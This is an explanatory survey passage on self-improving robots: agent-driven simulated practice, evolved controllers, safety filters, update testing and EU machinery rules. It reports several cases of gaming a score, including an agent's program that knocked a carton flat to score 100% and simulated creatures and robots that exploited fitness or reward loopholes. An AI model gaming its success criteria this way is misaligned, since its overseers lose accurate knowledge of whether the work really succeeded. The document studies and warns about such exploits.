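The first graph for making popcorn on a stove succeeded in 33% of simulated trials. The agents changed the grasping method, set the vision software to look for the pan's handle and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After ten rounds, which took at most two and a half hours, the success rate reached 94%. The real robot then succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts.

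Much of the robot's performance comes from the ready-made skills. On two simpler tasks with groceries, the first graph already succeeded at least 93% of the time in simulation, so the agents didn't need to practise. When Chen and colleagues asked for free-form programs instead of graphs, the success rate fell to zero. But they used a small, cheap language model, and ASPIRE's results suggest that stronger models can succeed without the graph.

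GaP requires 3D models of the objects and a known workspace. In November 2026, Berkeley announced a test in which an agent built the simulator itself. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that GPT-6 Astra watched a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod and recreated the scene, including the squashy sponge, in less than an hour. A program developed in this simulator worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and pushed it over. The researchers then gave the agent a video of the failure, and it corrected both the simulator and the program.

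The same report describes a commercial use at Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots. Agents analyse sorting data and update the robots' behaviour. The update runs on about 30% of the company's US fleet and lets each robot sort over 15,000 more parcels a year, or about 41 a day.

A simulator built from a video may contain important errors. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to catch them before practice begins. A person steers a real robot through a task once. An agent then rebuilds the scene in a simulator, and a program replays the person's commands there. If the real robot picked up an apple and the simulated one fails to, something in the simulated scene is wrong.

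The demonstration also defines success, because its last moment shows how the objects should end up. Agents can exploit loose definitions. When the goal was only to have a carton on a box, one program scored 100% by knocking the carton flat. It scored 0% once the carton had to stand upright, as in the demonstration.

The agent then improves its program over two to eight rounds of simulated practice. Average success on eight tasks was 27% without practice and 97% with it. The finished programs ran unchanged on four real robots and succeeded in 223 of 280 trials (80%). Two of the robots, both with fixed arms, succeeded more than 90% of the time. A humanoid succeeded in only 13 of 40 trials, because its body shifted whenever its arms moved and the program didn't correct for this.

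Sun and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into their simulated scenes. Practice usually still worked, but when the table was 2 cm too low, a poor cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height. It succeeded 98% of the time in that scene, which gave the agent no reason to revise it. The resulting programs succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time in the correct scene. Replaying the demonstration and comparing images revealed 13 of the 16 errors in size or height that broke a working skill.

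The agent in *Cléo* (2026), published in December, can train a robot without a demonstration of the task. It builds a simulated environment, generates data in it, trains a policy and repeats these steps until the policy is ready for a real robot. Only the trained policy runs on the robot, so the robot can react quickly, unlike the touch-guided arm in *TacZero*, which had to keep waiting for a language model.

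### How autonomous are these systems?

| System | Where it learns | What it keeps for later tasks | What people provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | mainly on real robots | a written summary of what worked | safety limits, labelled recordings, feedback on resets and scoring, initial training code |
| ASPIRE | mostly in simulation; some skills on a real robot | a library of tested notes | robot functions; for the cube, advice, scrambling and resets |
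| GaP | in simulation | its skill library | object models, workspace layout, 51 initial skills |
| RESET | in simulation | the rebuilt scene and definition of success, for use by other robots | one demonstration per task, a check of the definition of success, calibration of each robot |
| Cléo | in simulation | the trained policy | robots and tasks, but no demonstrations |

In every case, people also choose the tasks. ENPIRE comes closest to running real-world research by itself, but only after people have helped to set up automatic scoring and resetting for each task. RESET needs much less preparation. A person had to correct its definition of success for only one task in eight, the carton task, but that error would have made a useless program look perfect.

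These systems also differ in what they carry over. ENPIRE's agents used their summary of pin insertion when they moved on to graphics cards. Xiao and colleagues report a high success rate there but don't say how much the summary contributed. RESET mostly passes on the problem and little of the solution. For the humanoid, which has five-fingered hands, 87% of the skill functions were written from scratch, but it still reached 77% success in simulation.

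The systems take even more from pretrained models. ENPIRE, GaP and RESET all use versions of SAM, an image model that outlines objects. ENPIRE's version found only 10 of 20 objects in a test with small images and the original descriptions. Larger images and descriptions rewritten by the agent raised this to 17. Practice with the arm wouldn't help with objects that the robot can't find.

The choice of language model makes the largest difference to success. When Lu and colleagues changed only the model behind ASPIRE, success on one set of ten simulated tasks ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. ASPIRE never retrains the model, so experience can improve only its programs and notes, which limits how far its improvements can compound.

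## Evolving robot controllers by selection on real machines

Artificial evolution, unlike ENPIRE's coding agents, makes its changes at random, so nobody has to work out why one controller did better than another. (A controller here is the same thing as a policy, usually a very small neural network.)

### One generation, step by step

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole process on a real wheeled robot, which had to drive around a corridor without touching the walls. Each generation went through the same steps:

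1. **Population.** The program starts with 80 controllers. Each is a list of about 20 numbers, the connection strengths of a small network, which are random at first.
2. **Trial.** Each controller in turn drives the robot for 80 actions of 0.3 seconds, or 24 seconds. The wheels then turn at random speeds for five seconds, so that the next controller doesn't inherit a good or bad starting position.
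3. **Fitness.** A formula scores the trial, much as a reward does in reinforcement learning.
4. **Selection.** The program fills the next generation with copies of the old controllers, giving more copies to those with higher scores.
5. **Recombination.** It pairs the copies at random. One pair in ten swaps everything after a random point in the two lists.
6. **Mutation.** It changes each number with a probability of 20%, by up to 0.5 in either direction.

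In the simplest form of selection, the average number of copies of controller $i$ is

$$n_i = \frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar f$ is the population's average. If the average is 0.1, a controller that scores 0.25 gets 2.5 copies on average. One that scores 0.02 gets 0.2 copies on average, and has about an 82% chance of getting none at all.

A single robot has to test the controllers one after another. With 80 controllers, 100 generations and 30 seconds per trial, this takes

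$$80 \times 100 \times 30\ \text{s} = 240{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 67\ \text{hours}$$

Eighty robots working in parallel would need 50 minutes.

### Sixty-five hours in a corridor

Floreano and Mondada's robot, the Khepera, is 55 mm across and weighs 70 g. It has two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. Its fitness for each action was

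$$\Phi = V\left(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\right)(1-i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between them and $i$ is the reading of the most active sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that drives straight at $V = 0.6$ with a sensor reading of 0.2 scores 0.48. If one wheel turns slightly faster than the other, so that $\Delta v = 0.09$, the score drops to 0.34. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a robot that stands still scores 0, so it can't settle for standing as the HoneyBadger did.

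Each generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took about 65 hours. In the first few generations, most controllers spun on the spot, and the best moved forward at 2 mm/s. By the 50th generation, the best controllers drove smooth laps without touching the walls. They also worked on other Khepera robots and in new surroundings.

The successful controllers had two features that the formula did not specify. The robot is round and can drive equally well in either direction, but in every run the successful controllers drove with the six sensors in front. Controllers that drove the other way got stuck in corners and soon died out. The best controllers never drove faster than 48 mm/s, although the motors could reach 80 mm/s. At full speed, the robot would have covered 24 mm between sensor readings, in a corridor only 8 to 12 cm wide.

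Nobody showed the robot what to do or reset it, but people had chosen the formula and the structure of the network. The Khepera spent most of its time crashing into walls but still ran reliably for weeks. A heavier robot might not have survived the collisions.

In a second experiment, reported in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996), the robot had a simulated battery that ran down in 20 seconds and recharged when the robot drove over a black patch under a lamp. The fitness formula rewarded only speed and distance from obstacles, and the robot earned nothing while it was on the patch. But a controller that kept recharging could drive for up to three times as long and earn more fitness. The experiment ran for 240 generations over ten days, and the only help the robot needed was new bulbs for the lamp. By the end, the best controller regularly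 returned to the patch with about a tenth of its charge left.

With a real battery, the same experiment would have taken about six years. When Floreano and Mondada made the task harder by adding obstacles, almost 1,000 hours of evolution produced controllers that could find the patch from only a few starting positions. They suggested also letting each controller learn during its trial.

### Robots that pass numbers to one another

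In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved controllers on eight robots at once, without a central program to choose the parents. The robots, each 12 cm across, had to drive to a lamp in the middle of a pen, and an electrified floor kept them powered. Each robot had its own controller, unlike the fleet of 96 robots that shared one policy. A controller consisted of four whole numbers from −8 to 7, which allowed only $16^4 = 65{,}536$ possible controllers.

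Each robot kept an energy score $E$ between 10 and 255, unrelated to its electrical power. Reaching the lamp added 127 points. From time to time the robot broadcast one of its four numbers, sometimes raised or lowered by 1, and each broadcast cost it a point. Another robot within a few centimetres could replace its own number with the one it received. The probabilities of sending and accepting were roughly

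$$p_{\text{send}} = \frac{E}{255}, \qquad p_{\text{accept}} = 1 - \frac{E}{255}$$

Suppose a robot with 204 points meets one with 51. The first sends a number with probability 0.8 and the second accepts it with probability 0.8, so a number passes from the better robot to the worse one 64% of the time, and the other way only 4% of the time.

At the start all the numbers were zero and no robot moved, so the researchers placed the robots close together, where they could exchange mutations. Within 20 minutes, the group was reaching the lamp four times a minute. By the end of the 140-minute runs (about 19 robot-hours each), the group did slightly better than robots with the best controller the researchers could design by hand. They estimated a 93.5% probability that evolution was really better, a little short of the usual 95% standard.

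Most of the evolved robots approached the lamp in loops. The hand-designed path was more direct, but robots had to follow it slowly because they read their light sensors too rarely to correct their course at full speed.

Two built-in routines replaced manual resets. One sent a robot back to the edge of the pen after it reached the lamp, and the other freed robots that got stuck. Watson and colleagues reported that the hardware still needed almost constant attention. A population of eight was enough for a controller with four numbers, but this is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a controller with thousands of numbers.

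### Bodies from a 3D printer

Evolution can also change a robot's body, but then each trial needs a new robot. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, tested about 100,000 designs per run. The three robots they printed took at least 12 hours each, and printing 100,000 at 12 hours each would take 137 years. They therefore ran the evolution in a simulator and built only a few of the winners.

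The population was 200 machines that began with no parts. Mutations added, removed or altered bars, motors that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons that drive the motors. Fitness was the distance a machine moved in a fixed time. The first movement usually took several tens of generations to appear, because a machine needs at least one neuron with a changing output connected to a motor. After 300 to 600 generations, the researchers printed three designs in plastic and snapped in the motors by hand.

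| Machine | Distance in the simulator | Distance on a real floor, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

Of the three machines, the one that was slowest in the simulator went furthest on the real floor. The limbs of the other two slipped because the simulated floor had unrealistic friction. The robots had no sensors, so they couldn't react to slipping.

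### Why evolution finds loopholes

The friction error was an accident of the model, but selection can make such errors matter more. It acts only on the score, so a design that gets a high score from a mistake in the simulator spreads as easily as one that works. Suppose one machine in a population of 200 finds a flaw that doubles its fitness compared with all the others. If its descendants inherit the trick, the odds that a randomly chosen machine has it double every generation:

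$$\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = 2^g\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Starting from $p_0 = 1/200$, the trait reaches about half the population after eight generations, unless chance eliminates it early. The search tests thousands of random variants, so it is likely to find even a rare flaw. A loophole is often easier to find than a real solution, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' stories.

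In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk, and he defined fitness as average speed over the ground during ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. If a 10-metre tower topples about its foot, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which gives an average speed of 0.5 m/s over the ten seconds without a step. Some creatures somersaulted to get further. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to measure.

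Reinforcement learning has this problem too. The A1 robot used a similar loophole when it learned to dive onto its head. Testing on a real machine removes the simulator's errors but not those in the fitness formula. It can also tie a solution to one piece of hardware. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of the lab, and it relied on quirks of that chip.

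### A store of 13,000 gaits

A program that keeps copying the best controllers can end up with a population of close relatives. The MAP-Elites algorithm instead keeps the best controller of each kind. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used it in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries.

They described each way of walking by how much of the time each foot was on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Six legs with five options each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ slots. After storing some random gaits to start with, the program repeated four steps in a simulator:

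1. Pick a stored gait at random and copy it.
2. Randomly change some of the 36 numbers that control the legs.
3. Simulate the new gait, measuring its speed and how much it uses each leg.
4. Store it if its slot is empty or holds a slower gait, and otherwise discard it.

The program keeps a slow gait as long as it is the fastest in its slot. A slow gait can also lead to a better one, because a mutated copy may belong in a different slot. After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the store held about 13,000 gaits. At five seconds per gait, the same tests would have taken a real robot more than six years. The researchers expected the slot for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to stay empty, but the program found a gait for it in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

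When the real robot notices that it has slowed down, it searches this store by trial and error. It doesn't need to know what has broken. It tries the most promising gait, measures its speed and revises its predictions for similar ones. After one test, ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for gait $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k\,\bigl(m - P(x_1)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the speed in the simulator, $x_1$ is the gait it tested, $m$ is the speed it measured and $k$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose a gait that reached 0.30 m/s in the simulator manages only 0.10 on the damaged robot. A similar gait ($k = 0.8$) with a simulated speed of 0.28 m/s falls to 0.12, while a very different one ($k = 0.1$) with a speed of 0.25 falls only to 0.23. So the robot now tries something very different. It also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain, and it stops once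 it has found one that reaches at least 90% of the best remaining prediction.

Cully and colleagues tested each kind of damage 40 times on the real robot, using eight separately evolved stores:

| Damage | Standard hand-designed gait | Typical speed after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
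| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Recovery typically took 66 seconds and eight trials, and 90% of recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds. A robot arm also coped with 14 combinations of stuck or misaligned joints, usually in less than half a minute. Without the store, the same kind of search had to set all 36 numbers directly, and it found no gait that worked.

The robot needed no demonstrations, though people supplied the simulator and decided how to describe a gait. The population of gaits evolved entirely in simulation. It stayed fixed on the real robot, and the robot only learned which gaits still worked.

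### Evolved bodies that run outdoors

Recent work on robot bodies mostly follows the suggestion Floreano and Mondada made after their failure with obstacles. An outer loop searches for bodies, and an inner loop trains a controller for each one. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) explains that without the inner loop, a promising body may do badly just because its controller was made for a different body. Another study, on evolving bodies and controllers together, states its conclusion in its title, *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025).

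*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive hardware tests. The building block is a ball containing a motor, battery and computer, with a 24 cm link on either side. Each block can roll and jump by itself, and people can bolt five together into about 100 billion different bodies. The researchers trained a network to compress each design into eight numbers, then searched over those numbers for new designs in a simulator. Each candidate learned to walk from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a million steps of practice.

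They built three of the designs, one each with three, four and five blocks. All three walked outdoors over bricks, grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training, although they had practised only on a flat simulated floor. The three-block robot sometimes flipped over on slippery ground, but it had learned to right itself.

Lipson and Pollack's machines repeated fixed movements on an indoor floor. The new robots sense their own tilt and joint angles and react to them, and they practised with randomly varied friction, mass and joint properties. The algorithm that chose their bodies predicts from earlier results which design to test next, as the injured six-legged robot did with its gaits. Designs therefore don't inherit anything from parents, so the algorithm isn't strictly evolutionary.

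Training a new controller for every body takes a lot of computing. *Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary Specialists* (2026) reduces this by keeping a varied set of specialist policies to support the search. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses a single policy that accounts for the robot's body shape. Its four-legged robot, Dogger, has interchangeable parts and adjustable springy knees. Dogger walked outdoors for 17 minutes without falling, but one continuous trial is not enough to estimate how often it falls.

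Evolution with trials on physical machines is much less widespread. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (2026) cites an experiment that evolved a real four-legged robot's adjustable body together with its controller, but finds that such evidence still comes mainly from experimental systems.

### When selection beats learning from gradients

For training one controller on one robot, gradient-based reinforcement learning is usually the better choice. It uses the critic to calculate how to change every number in the policy, and it can learn from each step of an attempt. An evolutionary algorithm like Floreano and Mondada's uses only a single score from each attempt. The Khepera carried out 640,000 actions over 100 generations, 32 times as many as the HoneyBadger needed to learn to walk in eight minutes. The robots and tasks differ, and the algorithms are three decades apart,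 but walking on four legs is no easier than driving along a corridor.

Random mutation also becomes less efficient as controllers grow. If a controller has $n$ numbers, only a fraction of a random change typically points in the direction of fastest improvement:

$$\text{useful fraction} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 20% for 25 numbers but 0.1% for a million. Real gradients are noisy estimates, so their advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Where trials are quick to run, a large population can make up for the inefficiency. Lehman and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms have competed with reinforcement learning at Atari games, where networks often have millions of connections. A physical robot can't run enough trials for this approach to work.

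Selection has the advantage when there is no gradient to follow. A program can calculate the effect of slightly strengthening a connection in a network, but a robot's number of legs can change only in whole steps. There is also no gradient between whole training methods, which ENPIRE's agents chose among by keeping the ideas that scored well. A population is also useful when one good solution isn't enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the six-legged robot one fast gait, which might have depended on the leg it later lost.

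## Safety when a physical machine learns by trial and error

The Khepera could crash into walls for weeks because it weighs only 70 g. Larger robots hit harder. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops half a metre in a fall releases about 170 joules, seven times as much as the 12 kg HoneyBadger does when its centre of mass drops 20 cm. A robot that is still learning also makes movements that nobody has tested.

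### Four hazards

At the start of training, a policy has not yet learned which movements are harmful. Over the four tasks that Hu and colleagues' Tiago robot practised, learning with SLAC's compact actions led to 5 safety violations in total, while learning from scratch with the full range of commands led to 45. A policy already trained on the tasks in simulation had 130, perhaps because it made large, purposeful movements that didn't suit the real robot.

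Practice also wears out the robot, even when no single movement is violent, as happened to the Open Ant's feet. Training does not favor policies that spare the hardware unless the reward penalizes wear, as the HoneyBadger's did by penalizing motor torque.

A robot may also satisfy its reward in a way nobody intended. The model car that barely moved and the HoneyBadger that stood still did no harm, but the A1's first reward encouraged it to dive onto its head.

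Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. In the fleet study, a policy for assembling a stool almost stopped working after it learned from human corrections on a single robot, so its earlier test result no longer applied. An update could also erase a safety behavior, such as slowing down near people.

In all these cases the harm was to the robot or its performance. This is weak evidence about the danger to people, because many of the robots were small, staff were usually watching, and research papers aren't accident records. An accident can be attributed to on-robot learning only if it happens during the robot's own practice or results from an update based on that practice. If a robot with a fixed policy hits a worker, the cause may be its earlier training, but not on-robot learning.

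### Limits on force, speed and space

The simplest safeguard is a limit that the policy can't change. In ENPIRE, a cap on the gripper's force made badly aimed insertions stall before they broke anything. The hobbyists with the cheap arm found that limiting the robot to a small working space can also speed up learning.

Around people, industrial robots often use speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as somebody approaches. In a simple version, the distance between them must be at least

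$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_b$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the time the robot takes to react and $t_b$ is the time it takes to brake. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4, the distance must be at least 1.1 metres. If the robot is moving at only 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, 36 cm is enough. Real installations add a margin for sensor errors.

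Such limits do not depend on what the robot is doing. A push that is harmless with an open hand can injure someone if the hand holds a screwdriver. An arm can stay within its working space and still knock over a glass. On a legged robot, a limit can even cause an accident, as when the safety stop that protects the HoneyBadger's joints made it fall.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the motors. If the action would leave the robot unable to avoid an accident, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

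Consider a wheeled robot driving towards a wall. It is at distance $d$, its speed is $v$ and it can brake at a rate of at most $b$. The distance it needs to stop is $v^2/2b$, so its safety margin is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

As long as $h$ is zero or more, the robot can still stop in time. These situations form the safe set. To keep the robot inside it, the filter allows an action only if

$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

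where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\kappa$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function (CBF). For this robot, the condition limits the acceleration $a$ towards the wall:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the robot is 30 cm from the wall and moving at 0.5 m/s, with $b = 1$ m/s² and $\kappa = 2$ per second. It needs 12.5 cm to stop, so the margin $h$ is 17.5 cm and the largest acceleration allowed is −0.3 m/s². If the policy outputs +0.5 m/s², the filter makes the robot brake at 0.3 m/s² instead. At 60 cm from the wall, the limit would be +0.9 m/s² and the filter would not change the policy's action. When the margin reaches zero, the filter applies full braking.

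When a robot has many joints and several constraints, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program (QP), to find the permitted action closest to the policy's choice. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) uses this approach to correct learned policies' commands on real robots.

The alternative is to train the policy itself to be safe, for example by sometimes ending an attempt when it breaks a constraint. This makes violations rarer, but *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* points out that it doesn't ensure the policy will satisfy the constraint in every situation. A policy that acts 50 times a second and breaks a constraint in one action out of 10,000 will break it every 200 seconds on average.

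### Filters that are themselves learned

An engineer can write down the safety margin for a car and a wall. This is much harder for a humanoid with 29 joints, so some researchers train a critic to estimate the margin.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter with three stages. If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action that the critic rates as safe. If it finds none within a fixed number of steps, a fallback policy that has learned only to keep the robot safe takes over.

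The robot uses the same filter during and after training, so the policy learns what happens when the filter overrides it and tends to choose actions that don't need overriding. A policy trained without the filter might keep choosing actions that the filter has to override. If a policy was trained with the filter, the filter should stay on afterwards, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the dangers that the filter handled. A similar problem arose in AutoSERL when the automatic corrections stayed on for too long and the robot's success rate began to fall.

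*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two ways of checking for danger in a set of simulated tasks. A value-based filter uses a learned network to estimate whether the robot's situation is safe. This greatly reduced violations during training but didn't eliminate them. A rollout-based filter simulates what would happen if the fallback policy took over after the proposed action, and checks that the robot would end up somewhere safe. With this filter, a simulated car had no violations.

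The second result depends on knowing a situation that is certain to be safe. For the car, that is standing still. A humanoid mid-step has no equivalent, because it falls over if it stops. The car's filter could also predict the future perfectly by running the same simulator the car was driving in, which isn't possible for a robot in the real world.

### Why a guarantee depends on the model and the sensors

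The mathematical proof that the robot will not hit the wall assumes that the numbers in the formula are correct. On a wet floor, for example, the robot might brake at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1. When it is 20 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s, the filter calculates a safety margin of 7.5 cm, but the robot needs 25 cm to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall at about 0.22 m/s.

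A sensor error has the same effect. If the distance sensor reads 5 cm too high, the robot may try to stop 5 cm past the wall's surface. If a camera doesn't detect a person, for instance because the robot's own arm is in the way, the filter can't calculate a margin for that person.

Engineers can assume the worst plausible values, such as a wet floor and a sensor that reads 5 cm too high. The robot then drives more slowly everywhere, including on dry floors. If the assumptions are too cautious, it may hardly be able to move near people or furniture, and so learn little there. Wear also gradually changes a learning robot's brakes, joints and sensors, so a value that was cautious in the first week may not be in the tenth.

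### Recovering and falling

When prevention fails, a separate recovery policy or routine can limit the consequences. Several of the robots described earlier had one, such as the A1's policy for standing up and the racing cars' routines for getting away from a wall. These mainly reduce the need for human help. They protect the robot only if they take over early enough, so Eysenbach and colleagues had their reset policy step in before the robot reached a situation it couldn't get out of.

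A humanoid robot can't always recover its balance, but it can control how it lands. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for this in simulation and transferred it to a real Unitree G1. They gave it few instructions on how to fall, because damage affects a robot differently from a person. People will sacrifice a wrist, which heals, to protect their head, but a robot with a broken wrist stops working until somebody repairs it.

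The reward penalised forces on every part of the body, with an extra penalty for the head, torso and pelvis. It also penalised joints that slammed into their limits. During training, simulated pushes came from all directions and grew stronger over time, and some motors failed. The robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spread the impact over several joints, and to spread its legs so its body was lower when it hit the ground.

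An earlier version of the reward had simply encouraged the robot to brace itself with its arms. The simulated robot learned to hold them out straight and ram them into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The researchers noticed the problem before they used the real robot, so the badly chosen reward did no damage.

Shi and colleagues compared four ways of falling in 162 simulated situations, with pushes of 350 to 750 newtons and failures of single motors:

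| What the robot does as it falls | Result |
|---|---|
| Switches off all its motors | worst on all three measures: contact force, energy of movement, and joints hitting their limits |
| Keeps trying to walk or stand | more contact force and harder joint impacts than holding a fixed pose |
| Holds a fixed standing pose | least impact on the joint limits, but fairly high contact force |
| Uses the falling policy | lowest contact force and energy of movement, with slightly more impact on the joint limits |

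Emergency stops usually make a machine safe by cutting its power, but for a humanoid that led to the hardest falls (first row). The comparison measures only damage to the robot, so switching off may still be the right choice if a person is caught under its arm.

### Testing an update before its release

A robot that keeps learning after delivery needs a way to keep bad updates out. Nguyen and colleagues separate two loops. In the fast one, the robot works with a fixed policy. In the slow one, which takes hours to months, a program proposes a new version based on the robot's experience, and the robot adopts it only if

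$$s_{\tau+1} \in C(s_\tau)$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the current version of the whole system, including its policy, memory and body settings, $s_{\tau+1}$ is the proposed version, and $C$ is the set of acceptable changes. They suggest testing each change in a world model first, under human supervision. The wet floor could still cause a problem, because this test is reliable only for conditions the world model predicts correctly.

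They also propose measuring a safety-regression rate, which would track how updates affect safety. Their survey finds that no existing system explicitly ensures that an update preserves every ability safety depends on, and that most safeguards overlook changes to the robot's body.

Tests on the real robot need many attempts. Suppose a robot never knocked anything over, but after an update it does so in 2% of attempts. A test of 50 attempts would miss the change 36% of the time. By the same calculation as for the phone-packing robots, ruling out an accident rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without an accident, and in principle each update starts the count again. The fleet of 96 robots would need about two hours to make that many attempts, while the single arm that used FIND would need 40 hours, far longer than it spent learning.

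If an update is bad, the operator can go back to the previous version. This is easiest when the learning is confined to a small add-on. For example, removing a residual policy restores the original VLA exactly. Nguyen and colleagues see a general trend towards small, reversible changes. But going back restores only the software. It doesn't repair a cracked housing, and the old policy may no longer suit a robot whose joints have loosened since that policy was tested.

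### Can a robot learn if it may not make mistakes?

A robot that learns by trial and error needs some failures, because without them its critic has nothing to compare successes with. Learning While Deploying therefore steered its robots into failures on purpose.

One response is to let the robot fail where failure does little damage, such as on foam tiles or under the arm that held up ToddlerBot while it learned. However, the more a training site protects the robot, the less it resembles a kitchen with children and wine glasses, and the policy can't learn about things that are absent from its training.

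Another safeguard is to let the robot make its mistakes in simulation first, which suits a humanoid that falls 440 times before it can walk. But the Tiago experiments show that simulation doesn't automatically make the real robot safer, because the effect depends on what the robot learns there. Practising the tasks in simulation led to the most violations on the real robot, and learning gentle movements there led to the fewest.

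A third option is to start from a tested policy and allow only small corrections, as FIND does when its critic approves them. Limiting the size of each correction doesn't limit their total. If each correction can shift the hand by 1 mm and the robot makes ten a second, the hand can be 10 cm off course after ten seconds. The robot therefore also needs a limit on the total shift, or a filter that checks the hand's actual position.

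The robot doesn't need to make every kind of mistake, so the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. It has to drop some cubes to learn how to hold them, but engineers can build in a rule beforehand that it must keep its distance from people, so it doesn't have to learn this by hitting someone. The difficult cases are mistakes that nobody thought to rule out and that do serious damage the first time.

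### What EU law requires of machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and several of them bear directly on robots that learn after they are sold:

- **Risk assessment.** Before the sale, the manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable.
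- **Task and space.** The control system must not let the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- **Learning phase.** Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while it is learning, if this could lead to a hazardous situation.
- **Correction.** It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- **Records.** Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. A log of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale must be available for five years.
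- **Communication.** Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

These rules allow learning but favour designs in which the policy learns within limits it can't alter. FIND's fixed list of eight tasks would fit the rule on defined tasks fairly well, and its robot could announce which task it was about to try. A robot that invented its own tasks would be much harder to approve. Reward exploits also complicate the risk assessment, since nobody intends a robot to evolve that way, though a manufacturer could still be expected to foresee the well-known ones.

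The Regulation probably does not cover most research, because it excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A mass-produced humanoid bought by a laboratory may not qualify for this exemption, since it depends on what the machine was designed for. A company that builds robots for its own warehouse counts as a manufacturer and has to comply before it starts using them.

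### Which systems need an outside assessor

Manufacturers can assess the compliance of most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess, and two of them involve machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with built-in systems that have such behaviour. Both categories cover only systems that ensure a safety function, which is a function that protects against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails.

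The European Union explains in the Regulation's introduction that these systems could make harm more likely and more serious because they depend on data, are hard to inspect and act autonomously. This rule doesn't require an outside assessment for software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

The law doesn't define "self-evolving", and Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes a debate over how far the term extends. The main uncertainty is about a network that learned before the sale and then stayed fixed. It no longer evolves, but it depends on data and is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. On a plain reading, the rule would apply to robots roughly as follows:

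| System | Does it need an outside assessment as a self-evolving system? |
|---|---|
| Detector that stops the robot near people and keeps learning in use | yes |
| Learned safety filter that protects people and keeps learning in use | yes |
| Detector or filter trained before the sale and then fixed | disputed |
| Braking formula written by engineers | no, though other rules for safety devices may apply |
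| Policy that learns to fold shirts, with a separate system protecting people | no |

The last row matters most for the robots in this field. A policy can change every day without an outside assessor, as long as a separate system is responsible for safety. This is sensible if that system can cope with anything the policy might do.

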